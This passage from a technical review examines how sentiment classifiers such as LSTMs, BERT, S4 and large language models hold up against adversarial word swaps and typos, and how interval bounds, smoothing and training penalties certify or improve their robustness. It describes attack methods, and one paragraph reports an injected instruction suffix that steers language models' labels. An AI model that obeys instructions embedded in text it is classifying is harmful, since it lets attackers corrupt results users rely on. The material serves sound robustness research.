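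The program repeats these steps for every word and ends with a range for the logit. If the whole range for a positive review is above zero, no allowed edit can make the label negative, and the review counts as certified. If the range includes zero, the calculation doesn't show whether an allowed edit could change the label.

### Why the ranges widen in long reviews

In the example, the width of the cell state's range grew from 0.80 to 1.12 after one word. If every later word produced the same gate ranges, the cell state's range would approach −1.2 to 6.0. After tanh, that becomes −0.83 to 1.00, which covers most of the possible values, so the bound is almost useless. In a real LSTM, the gate ranges would also widen as the hidden state's range widened.

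Much of the excess width arises because the method treats each number as independent. The forget gate might reach its highest value with "silent", while the new content reaches its highest with "hushed". No edited review can have both words in the same position, but the bound combines their effects.

*STR-Cert* (2024), a paper on programs that read text in images, describes the same problem in existing methods for certifying LSTMs. These methods treat each step of the recurrence as another layer of a very deep network, so the loss of precision compounds. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) replaces boxes with polyhedra, which can represent relationships between quantities, such as two gates that rise together. It also adjusts the polyhedra to each example. But the paper's introductory example is a spoken command, which is much shorter than a typical review.

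Jia and colleagues tested whether a recurrent network can be certified on a task that requires memory. They trained an LSTM to judge whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. The training sequences had only 3 to 10 words, so the result shows that certification is possible on a memory task, but not that it extends to a 200-word review.

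### Training the network to keep the ranges narrow

Interval bounds become useful only when the network learns to keep them narrow, which Jia and colleagues achieve by changing the quantity that training minimises:

$$(1-\kappa)\, L + \kappa\, L_{\text{worst}}$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the loss at the worst end of the logit's range, and $\kappa$ is the weight on that loss. Suppose a positive review has a logit of 0.9 and a range from −0.4 to 1.6. The ordinary loss is 0.34 and the worst-case loss is 0.91. With $\kappa$ at 0.8, the value used for the IMDB LSTM, the total is 0.80. Training can lower the total by raising the logit or narrowing the range.

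Training begins with small boxes and little weight $\kappa$ on the worst case, then increases both. For the LSTM, this schedule gave 62.5% certified accuracy on held-out IMDB reviews. Starting with full-sized boxes but still raising $\kappa$ gradually lowered this to 43.7%. Jia and colleagues conclude that enlarging the boxes slowly is important. However, the LSTM reached 62.0% when both settings were at full strength from the start, so the effect of starting with full-sized boxes seems to depend on whether $\kappa$ also starts at full strength.

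The table gives the LSTM's results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Interval bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The LSTM trained with interval bounds has a true worst-case accuracy between 63.0% and 64.7%, so a better search could lower the measured accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. The augmented LSTM's worst-case accuracy could be from 0.0% to 33.0%.

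The LSTM had lower certified accuracy than simpler networks trained in the same way, which reached 68.9% for the bag-of-words model and 74.2% for the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds may be looser for recurrent networks because of their long chain of calculations.

An error analysis of the convolutional network showed that the training almost eliminated errors that required many swaps. The genetic attack now either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed completely.

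### The cost on ordinary reviews

This protection makes the classifier less accurate on unedited reviews. Bouri and Saoud trained a BiLSTM with interval bounds and measured 77.6% accuracy on the IMDB test set, compared with 89.1% after standard training. Jia and colleagues report a smaller drop for their convolutional network, from 89% to 81%.

Failure to generalise is not the main reason for this drop, because the convolutional network trained with interval bounds scored only 86% even on its training reviews, lower than the standard network's score on test reviews. Making the network wider or deeper did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

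The method also slows training. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in normal training. Checking the finished network is fast, however. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds for the convolutional network.

### Adversarial training with word vectors

Other methods search for harmful inputs that are quick to find, but they don't provide a proof. Bouri and Saoud tested two of them, ASCC and ATFL, on the same BiLSTM. Both use gradients, which show how a small change in each word vector would affect the loss.

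ASCC searches among weighted averages of a word's vector and those of its synonyms. In the example with "quiet", "silent" and "hushed", these averages form a triangle inside the box. The impossible point (0.4, 0.9) lies outside the triangle, so the classifier doesn't have to withstand it. ATFL uses gradients to choose actual word swaps and adds the edited reviews to the training data. It also trains the classifier to give an original review and its edited version similar logits.

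The table includes synonym encoding, the method that merges neighbouring words into shared tokens. All figures are for the BiLSTM on IMDB, in percent.

| Training | Unedited reviews | Under PWWS | Under genetic attack | Under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym encoding | 86.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| Interval bounds | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| ATFL | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |

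ATFL and ASCC beat interval bounds in every column. They lower accuracy on unedited reviews by only four or five points, while interval bounds lower it by more than eleven. On this evidence, adversarial training is the better choice for resisting known attacks. But a gradient search may miss the worst input, so a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further, and the table doesn't show by how much.

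These results also limit what we can conclude from the failure that Alzantot and colleagues reported. Their 1,000 edited reviews targeted the weaknesses of one finished network, but a network trained from scratch could develop different ones. A method fast enough to run throughout training can keep targeting the current network's weaknesses. This probably explains much of the improvement, though Alzantot and colleagues also used few examples.

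### Proofs that cover deleted and inserted words

The interval method of Jia and colleagues requires a fixed number of word positions, each with its own list of substitutes. Deleting a word moves all the later words forward, so the method doesn't apply. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduced ARC, a method that extends interval bounds to such edits.

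In ARC, each type of edit is a small program that finds the words it applies to and lists their possible replacements. The user sets how many times each edit may occur. In the paper's example, one edit may delete "to" or "the" from "to the movie", and another may change "movie" to "film" or "movies", each at most once. With three choices for the deletion ("to", "the" or neither) and three for the last word, there are nine possible texts, including the original.

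Many of these texts begin the same way, and an LSTM's state depends only on what it has read so far. ARC therefore calculates the state for a shared beginning once and reuses it. This still leaves too many states in a long review, so ARC groups them by position in the original text and by the edits already made. For instance, after "to the" with one deletion, the network has read either "to" or "the". ARC encloses the two states in a single box and continues from that box.

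Combining states makes the bounds looser. If an entry is between 1 and 2 for one text and between 10 and 12 for another, the combined range runs from 1 to 12, although neither text can produce a 5. But combining states also means that the number of calculations grows only in proportion to the length of the review.

Suppose a 200-word review has 50 words that an attacker may delete and 50 others with three possible substitutes each. An attacker who makes at most two deletions and two substitutions can produce about 14 million versions. ARC covers them all with only a few thousand LSTM updates. For a BiLSTM, ARC also runs the calculation on the reversed text with reversed rules.

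As with ordinary interval bounds, the network can be trained to reduce the worst-case loss that ARC calculates. ARC's main restriction is the number of edits. Bouri and Saoud write that it works well for up to two substitutions and that its performance drops significantly beyond that. Jia and colleagues' guarantee covers substitutions at every position but no deletions, so neither guarantee includes the other.

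### Certifying a vote over random copies

Interval bounds require a separate rule for every operation in the network, whereas randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a review and returns the most common label. Its guarantee applies to that label, not to the network's prediction on the original review.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words. Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie". If the two words' lists have 98 of 100 entries in common, the random replacement can be the same in 98% of cases, whichever word the review contains. The swap can therefore change the vote only in the other 2%. For a whole review, the largest possible change in a label's share of the vote is

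$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and the list for any of its synonyms. With ten words at 98% overlap and complete overlap elsewhere, $q$ is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18. If a positive review gets more than 68% of the votes for "positive", the attacker cannot push that share below half.

For many words, the overlap is complete. When a chain of synonyms connects no more than 100 words, they all get the same list, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. This resembles giving the words one shared token, except that the vote still depends on how the network responds to each random replacement.

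The length of the lists controls the balance between protection and accuracy. Ye and colleagues measured both for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum list length | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Short lists overlap less, so the vote can change more. Very long lists replace so many words with loosely related ones that the copies no longer reflect the reviewer's opinion.

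At the best setting, smoothing reached 81.2% certified accuracy on IMDB, against 79.7% for interval bounds. The gap was wider on an Amazon collection, at 24.9% against 14.0%. Smoothing can only estimate the vote from a sample of the copies, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, such as 1%. Interval bounds involve no sampling, so their guarantee doesn't carry that risk.

These experiments did not include an LSTM. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested smoothing on an LSTM and BERT, with news articles, Amazon reviews and IMDB reviews. It covers reordered, inserted and deleted words as well as synonyms, and uses a different kind of random noise for each. Average certified accuracy was 81.7%, but this combines both networks and all three collections. The guarantee covers only a limited amount of change. Protection against reordering is relevant to LSTMs because, in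 an earlier study the paper cites, reordering cut accuracy by an average of 18.3% for an LSTM-based model and 15.4% for BERT.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) write in *AdaptDel* that certificates based on adding noise to word vectors and reordering them typically fail to cover even small numbers of actual insertions, deletions and substitutions. Their own method makes each random copy of a review by deleting words. Two reviews that differ in one word become identical when the program deletes that word, so deletions alone can also certify insertions and substitutions.

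The simplest case has a fixed deletion rate and allows only substitutions. If the program deletes 90% of the words, a substituted word survives in 10% of the copies. Three substitutions can change at most 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%, of the votes, and four can change at most 34%, so a label with 80% of the votes is safe against any three substitutions but not necessarily against four. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and remain classifiable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. On the same texts, its certificates covered a median number of edited versions up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods.

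A guarantee that the predicted label will stay the same under any small number of edits is not always desirable for sentiment, because those edits include replacing "great" with "awful" or deleting "not", which may change the correct label. A short review such as "not good" should not be certifiable in this way. The guarantee makes more sense for long reviews, where changing three words rarely reverses the overall opinion.

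### Growth bounds for the LSTM cell

Bouri and Saoud's own method, Growth Bound Matrices (GBM), makes the LSTM cell less sensitive to its inputs. A derivative measures how fast an output changes as one input changes. In the matrix $M$, each entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on the size of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, over the whole permitted range of inputs. If input $j$ changes by $\delta_j$, the change in output $i$ is at most

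$$\sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

For example, if two inputs with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 change by 0.1 and 0.3, the output can change by at most 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss as a penalty, which reduced the sum from 96.50 to 45.33 on IMDB. A pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

Bouri and colleagues added a second penalty in S-GBT, which limits how fast the derivatives themselves change. With $T_{ijk}$ as the limit on a second derivative, the bound becomes

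$$\sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, |\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

The new term covers the joint effect of two inputs, and Bouri and colleagues argue that limiting it helps against attacks that combine swaps. They also write that S-GBT gives tighter guarantees, but the formula does not support this. The limits in $M$ already hold over the whole range, so the first term is a valid bound by itself and adding the second can only make it looser. Any benefit must come from how the extra penalty affects training.

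### Are the reported guarantees proofs?

Bouri and Saoud write that GBM achieves 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than interval bounds. In their results, however, 84.3% is the BiLSTM's accuracy under the PSO attack, and the 16.7-point difference comes from the 67.6% that interval bounds scored under the same attack. The 84.3% is therefore the share of reviews the model still classified correctly after one search for a damaging edit, not the share for which a proof rules out such edits. The same BiLSTM scored 76.8% under PWWS, so its accuracy is at most 76.8% against an attacker who can use either method.

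These bounds also don't certify a whole review, because they cover only the last cell in each direction of the BiLSTM. That cell receives one word vector directly, and all the other words affect it through the hidden state and cell state. To certify a review, a program would have to bound how much edits to those other words can change the two states, and then how much those changes can affect the label. Chaining the bounds across hundreds of words would bring back the compounding problem of interval bounds. The method can still work as a training penalty because the LSTM uses the same weights at every position.

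S-GBT's figures have the same problem. Its headline result, 90.7% certified accuracy in classifying questions by topic, is also accuracy under the PSO attack. The table below gives both methods' results for the BiLSTM on IMDB, in percent. The S-GBT figures count only reviews classified correctly before the attack, so the last row converts them into shares of all test reviews.

| Training | Unedited reviews | Under PWWS | Under genetic attack | Under PSO |
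|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBM, as reported | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| S-GBT, as reported | 88.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| S-GBT, share of all reviews | 88.4 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.7 |

Bouri and colleagues report that S-GBT gains 7.8 to 9.3 points over GBM. These gains are real if the GBM figures are shares of only the correctly classified reviews. But the earlier paper's description suggests that they are shares of all randomly sampled reviews, in which case S-GBT is slightly worse than GBM under all three attacks.

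The S-GBT paper also reports inconsistent results. In a separate test of different penalty strengths, the BiLSTM's best accuracy under PWWS was 82.0%, while the main results give 86.1%. The convolutional network's best accuracy in that test was 86.1%, while the main results give 80.3%.

GBM still looks like a useful defence. It kept the BiLSTM's accuracy on unedited reviews at 89.6%, slightly above the 89.1% from standard training, and made all three attacks much less successful. But PSO is supposed to be a stronger search than PWWS, and it was 7.5 points less effective against GBM, which is a reason for caution. The penalty may have made the classifier's scores less informative to PSO without removing the harmful edits. A search designed for this defence could test that explanation.

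### What changes in the word vectors

Training with interval bounds changes how the network represents synonyms. Jia and colleagues insert a small trainable layer between the fixed GloVe vectors and the rest of the network, and calculate the boxes after this layer. The layer can then rearrange the word vectors so that a box fits closely around each group of substitutes. Without the layer, or with the boxes calculated before it, they couldn't train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out IMDB reviews.

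They measured the average width of each box relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. The convolutional network's boxes were narrower than those around the original GloVe vectors for 78.2% of words with substitutes after training with interval bounds, but for only 54.5% after standard training. The other types of network showed the same pattern.

Narrower boxes should bring the weights of synonyms closer together, so that many small swaps no longer add up to change the label. This fits the finding that errors requiring many swaps nearly disappeared.

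It may also explain part of the lost accuracy. Suppose a chain of ten neighbouring word pairs connects "good" to "bad", and training keeps the weights in each pair within 0.1 of each other. The weights of "good" and "bad" can then differ by at most 1.0, which limits how strongly the classifier can respond to a real difference in opinion.

### Edits outside the guarantee

Jia and colleagues' certificates do not apply to a review with an inserted word, a rewritten sentence or a synonym outside their list. Bouri and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work for S-GBT. ARC and the broader smoothing methods cover some changes in length, but a paraphrase can alter far more words than their limits allow.

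Interval bounds can in principle include typos, as Jia and colleagues point out, but a word has many more misspellings than synonyms, and each one added would widen the box around that word. Correcting the spelling first would reduce the number of variants, but the certificate would have to account for the corrector's mistakes.

Ye and colleagues suggest covering words outside the list by adding the unknown-word token (UNK) to every word's set of synonyms. For a word-level LSTM, this would also cover any typo that turns into UNK. But their guarantee has to hold even if an attacker changes every word at once, so any review could become a string of UNK tokens. A positive and a negative review of the same length could then become the same text, which no classifier could label correctly for both. The suggestion can work only if there is a limit on how many words the attacker may replace with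 UNK.

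## Whether other kinds of model share the weakness

An LSTM passes a state from word to word, but this recurrence explains little of its fragility, because two models without it were almost as fragile under the same edits. In Jia and colleagues' synonym attack on IMDB, the LSTM's accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended convolutional network and 9.6% for a model that averages word vectors.

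Bouri and Saoud compared a convolutional network with a BiLSTM on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, without any defence.

| Collection and network | No attack | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
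| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 |

The BiLSTM did slightly worse on film reviews and slightly better on questions, so neither network is consistently sturdier.

Recurrence matters more when the defence is training with interval bounds. After this training, the convolutional network kept about 76% accuracy under attack on IMDB, and the BiLSTM kept about 68%. With the growth-bound penalty, the two networks were within 1.2 points of each other under every attack. The BiLSTM's disadvantage therefore seems to come from the interval bounds, which widen at each recurrent step.

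### A recurrent network without gates

S4 is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that updates its state without gates:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B v_t$$

$$y_t = C h_t + D v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the current word vector, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the layer's output. Training sets the four matrices, which then stay the same for every word. If an attacker replaces word $w$ with $s$, the layer's output $k$ words later changes by

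$$C A^k B \,(v_s - v_w)$$

for any $k$ of at least 1. No other word in the review appears in this formula. Within one S4 layer, the effects of several swaps add up exactly, and "not" cannot change the effect of the word after it. Interactions between words have to come from other parts of the network.

If adding up word contributions makes a classifier fragile, S4 should be fragile too. Bouri and Saoud's S4 scored 88.1% on unedited IMDB reviews, but they write that it "struggles against adversarial attacks". Even with their penalty, its accuracy was only 49.4% under PWWS, 42.6% under PSO and 52.6% under TextFooler. With the same penalty, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 76.8% under PWWS and 84.3% under PSO.

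This single experiment does not show that S4 is inherently weaker than an LSTM. The penalty cut the S4 network's total sensitivity by 43% and the BiLSTM's by 53%, and the two networks also differed in size. Bouri and Saoud leave Mamba, a newer state-space model whose matrices depend on the current word, to future work.

### BERT under typos

BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all the words of a text together. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of information from the other positions. BERT also differs from the LSTMs in its pretraining and in splitting words into pieces, so comparing it with an LSTM measures the combined effect of all these differences.

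The typo experiment by Pruthi and colleagues helps separate them. The table gives accuracy on the two-way Stanford Sentiment Treebank when the attacker can use any of the four kinds of letter edit. Brackets show the percentage of correct labels lost. In the last two rows, a word recogniser first corrects the text, replacing any word it cannot identify with a neutral one.

| Classifier | No edit | One edit | Two edits |
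|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level BiLSTM | 79.2 | 58.6 (26%) | 40.2 (49%) |
| Character-level BiLSTM | 70.3 | 32.6 (54%) | 14.0 (80%) |
| BERT | 90.3 | 45.8 (49%) | 24.6 (73%) |
| Word-level BiLSTM with recogniser | 80.1 | 63.2 (21%) | 54.0 (33%) |
| BERT with recogniser | 88.3 | 75.0 (15%) | 68.0 (23%) |

Without the recogniser, BERT loses about as much accuracy as the character-level BiLSTM, even though BERT is a transformer and the BiLSTM is recurrent. Like the BiLSTM, BERT receives a different input for nearly every misspelling. It might split "beuatiful" into "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", and split another typo differently. BERT's accuracy fell to 46.2% with one inserted letter, but only to 64.1% with one swap.

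With the recogniser, both classifiers have a sensitivity of 11.3%, so an attacker can produce about the same number of different inputs for either. BERT then loses a smaller share of its correct labels than the BiLSTM does. Its poor result without the recogniser therefore seems to come mostly from how words are fed to it.

Further training on typos helped BERT little. After training on random one-letter edits, its accuracy under one chosen edit fell to 41.0%. Repeated training on edited text it had misclassified raised the figure only to 47.0%. Pruthi and colleagues found that these networks could not handle typos in words that the attacks had not altered during training.

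### BERT under word swaps

BERT has resisted whole-word substitutions better than an LSTM, though still not well. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) ran three attacks on sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. One, A2T, uses gradients to choose which words to replace and takes substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors. Another, their own genetic search GAversary, finds substitutes that fit the four words on either side, then keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label.

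| Attack | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| A2T | 44.3 | 38.6 | 59.8 |
| BAE | 27.6 | 25.0 | 36.5 |
| GAversary | 5.8 | 7.0 | 19.5 |

BERT kept the most accuracy under every attack, and its higher initial accuracy does not explain this. Under GAversary, it kept 23% of its correct labels, compared with 9% for the LSTM and 8% for the convolutional network.

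GAversary changed about a fifth of the words without restricting changes in meaning or part of speech. It replaced "undone" with "conquered" in one sentence and "the" with "per" in another. Some of these errors may therefore be reasonable responses to sentences whose meaning or grammar had changed.

The task mattered more than the type of network. GAversary lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 71 percentage points on the film sentences but only 30 on news articles, which it classified by topic. The articles are about twice as long, which may partly explain the smaller drop. A near-synonym of "election" or "goalkeeper" also usually indicates the same topic, while a near-synonym of "powerful" can easily suggest a different opinion.

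BERT is also vulnerable on full IMDB reviews. Bouri and Saoud report that TextFooler cuts an undefended BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%. With their growth-bound penalty, accuracy under attack is 90.6%. That is surprisingly high, because they derive the penalty only for LSTM, S4 and convolutional networks and use BERT to supply word vectors. The penalty does not directly limit how BERT's own layers respond to a word swap. The result also comes from one attack on 500 reviews.

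Researchers dispute how much of BERT's loss is a real weakness. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attack methods. They had people judge individual substitutions, then used those judgements to estimate how often a whole attack preserves the meaning. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning. Training on similar substitutions and adding a processing step after training together reduced the attacks' success rates to below 5%.

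This objection concerns the meaning of the edited texts more than their sentiment labels. It also applies to the LSTM results, since researchers used the same kinds of attack on both networks. It therefore lowers the estimated weakness of both, but doesn't show which is more robust.

### Why the order reverses in the BeamAttack study

One study seems to suggest that stronger networks resist light editing but do worse under heavy editing. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) tested a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa on five tasks, such as detecting propaganda and rumours. BeamAttack replaces words with substitutes from a language model that predicts hidden words, and it can also delete words. At each step it keeps the 10 to 60 most promising versions of the text and edits all of them further, so one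 poor early choice does not make the search fail.

Fazla and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by the number of words changed. Among attacks with one to three changes, the BiLSTM had the most failures, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. Among attacks with four or more changes, the order was reversed.

Nearly all the attacks succeeded, and each text enters the count only once. A network that fails less often after one to three changes must then fail more often after four or more. Invented figures for 100 texts show the effect:

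| Network | Fooled by 1 to 3 changes | Fooled by 4 or more | Fooled in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| BERT | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | 50 | 50 | 100 |

RoBERTa has the most failures in the third column because it still classified more texts correctly after the first three changes, which left more that could fail later. At no point has the attacker fooled RoBERTa on more texts in total than it has fooled the BiLSTM on. The reversal is therefore consistent with RoBERTa being the hardest network to fool throughout, and it is not evidence that RoBERTa is especially vulnerable to heavy editing.

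The ranking of the models on light edits also does not isolate the effect of architecture. RoBERTa had received adversarial training, and the researchers tuned the search separately for each network and task. The search also collects several successful versions and returns the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original, which may not be the one with the fewest changes.

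Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the edits kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. One edit turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The sample came entirely from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted RoBERTa, so it is weak evidence about the edits that changed the BiLSTM's predictions.

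The success rates of older attacks are better evidence for the order. DeepWordBug fooled the BiLSTM most often and RoBERTa least often on all five tasks. On the task of judging the credibility of news articles from their style, for example, it succeeded on 53% of texts against the BiLSTM, 29% against BERT and 21% against RoBERTa. BERT-ATTACK, which swaps whole words, gave the same order on four of the five tasks.

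BERT resisted DeepWordBug's typos better than the BiLSTM did, but Pruthi and colleagues found BERT more vulnerable. The difference probably comes from the search method, as it did for character-level LSTMs. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug does not search for the most harmful misspelling of each word.

### Large language models and edited reviews

A large language model can label a review's sentiment when asked, without training on labelled reviews. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, asked ChatGPT to label Amazon product reviews positive, neutral or negative. They changed at most one word per review.

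| Edit to one word | Accuracy on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| A word that sounds the same, such as "ore" for "or" | 84.5% |
| Typo | 76.4% |
| Look-alike letters | 65.4% |
| Synonym | 57.8% |

Replacing one word with a synonym lowered ChatGPT's score by 32 percentage points. That loss is hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' description of ChatGPT as robust, with some weakness to synonyms. In one of their film examples, its answer changed from positive to neutral when "cloth" replaced "fabric" in "a fabric of complex ideas".

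A change from positive to neutral counts as an error here, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for LSTM classifiers with only two classes. The edits differed in procedure as well as type. Ouyang and colleagues used a dictionary-based sentiment program to pick important words for the look-alike-letter and sound-alike-word edits, but they took the synonym procedure from PWWS.

The measurements also have problems. About 90% of the 983 Amazon reviews were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored slightly higher than ChatGPT did on the unedited text. None of the four accuracies after editing matches a whole number of correct answers out of 983, which suggests the edited sets were smaller. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the paper lists 1,101 test sentences, but every accuracy matches a whole number out of 31, including a fall from 25 correct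 to 12 after synonym replacement. ChatGPT could also give different answers to the same question, and the study does not subtract changes that would have happened without an edit.

More recent tests mostly use edits that do not adapt to the model. *Metamorphic testing* checks whether a program gives the same answer after a change that should not matter. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) reports that a transformer's sentiment labels stayed very consistent under synonym replacement, noticeably less so under typos, and mostly consistent when the word order changed. The paper takes the word-order result as a sign that the model understands context, but a classifier that ignored word order would be perfectly consistent on that test.

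Measurements of random typos on other tasks show wide differences between language models:

- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on requests to a voice assistant. Typos cost Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1.3 percentage points and the other competitive models 6.9 to 26. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model faced only one random set of typos.
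- *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied typos at a rate of 20% of characters. They changed 16.0% of the decisions of Tev1-0.8B, 8.0% of those of Tev1-4B and 6.0% of those of Nimble-9B. For Tev1-0.8B, at most 3% of decisions changed on descriptions of medical cases, which usually contain several clues to the right answer. Long reviews have a similar advantage.

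Random typos lowered the accuracy of LSTMs only slightly in most tests, so a small drop for a language model does not show that it is more robust than an LSTM.

Average accuracy can also hide how often answers change. Tran replaced words in multiple-choice science questions with words that people often confuse with them. Each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but about fifty of its answers changed, because the edits corrected some answers and made others wrong. An attacker would keep only the harmful edits. If each of 50 harmless-looking edits had an independent 3% chance of making a correct answer wrong, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. Real edits are not independent, because some texts are much more stable than others. Measuring the actual rate therefore requires a search for harmful edits, which none of these 2026 tests includes.

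Language models can also follow instructions in the text they are labelling, a weakness that ordinary sentiment classifiers lack. When *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) added a suffix designed to exploit this, sentiment accuracy fell from 93.0% to 47.5% for GPT-5 and from 90.5% to 85.0% for GPT-4o. This is a different class of attack from a typo or a synonym because the suffix adds an instruction.

### Sentiment directions in language models

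In a recurrent classifier, the running total of sentiment lies along one line in the hidden state. Language models have directions that look similar. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) cites work from 2023 that found sentiment directions in the middle layers of transformers. Researchers usually find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states of a finished model. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's entries, as an LSTM's final step does.

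A probe can predict sentiment very well and still respond to something else. Klein explains this with two scores. In an invented version, the first score is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The second is the same, but adds 0.6 if the reviewer writes "I". Positive reviews then score 1.0 or 1.6, and negative reviews 0 or 0.6. A cutoff of 0.8 separates them perfectly with either score, so the two scores are equally accurate. Inserting "I" into a review that lacks it reveals the difference, because only the second score changes.

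Klein ran this kind of test on probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, the sentiment label and an irrelevant feature agreed 90% of the time. Klein edited test reviews to change only the irrelevant feature and measured how far the score moved towards the opposite class. A shift of 100% equals the average distance between the classes. The table covers only probes that were statistically as good as the best one at predicting the label.

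| What the probe predicts | What the edit changes | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of an Amazon review | Whether the writer refers to themselves | 11% to 22% | 6% to 25% |
| Sentiment of an Amazon review | Whether the text has a negating word | 3% to 12% | 2% to 11% |
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 54% to 83% | 25% to 63% |

Some probes for opinions of the service moved most of the way to the opposite class when only the opinion of the food had changed. Neutral synonym swaps had little effect, typically moving the score by about 3% in the negation test on Amazon reviews. Klein did not search for the most harmful synonyms.

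The training sample caused most of the unwanted response on the Amazon reviews. The probes responded more to self-reference than to negating words, even though self-reference is almost equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%) and negating words are much more common in negative ones (64% and 30%). When Klein balanced the training data so that the irrelevant feature no longer predicted the label, the average shift fell to at most 8% in either direction.

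Klein's probes come from outside the language model and measure what a score responds to in the text, so they do not show whether the model itself uses those directions. In a recurrent classifier, by contrast, the network's own readout converts movement along the line into a label, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo changed the network's behaviour by removing parts of its state. There is also no single best direction, because many probes predict sentiment equally well but react differently to irrelevant edits. Du and colleagues found that the shared sentiment direction accounts for less than half of the difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart. Similarly, other units in the byte-level Amazon network could replace its sentiment unit.

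Klein's argument about accuracy also applies to an LSTM classifier, because it too learns its final weights from labelled reviews. Balancing the data helps in both cases. Kaushik and colleagues did this with pairs of original and rewritten reviews, which helped a BiLSTM.

Klein also tried removing the directions associated with the irrelevant feature before training the probe. For self-reference in Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the shift from 17% to 7% with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Both remedies require someone to identify and label the irrelevant feature in advance, but a synonym attack can exploit features nobody has identified.
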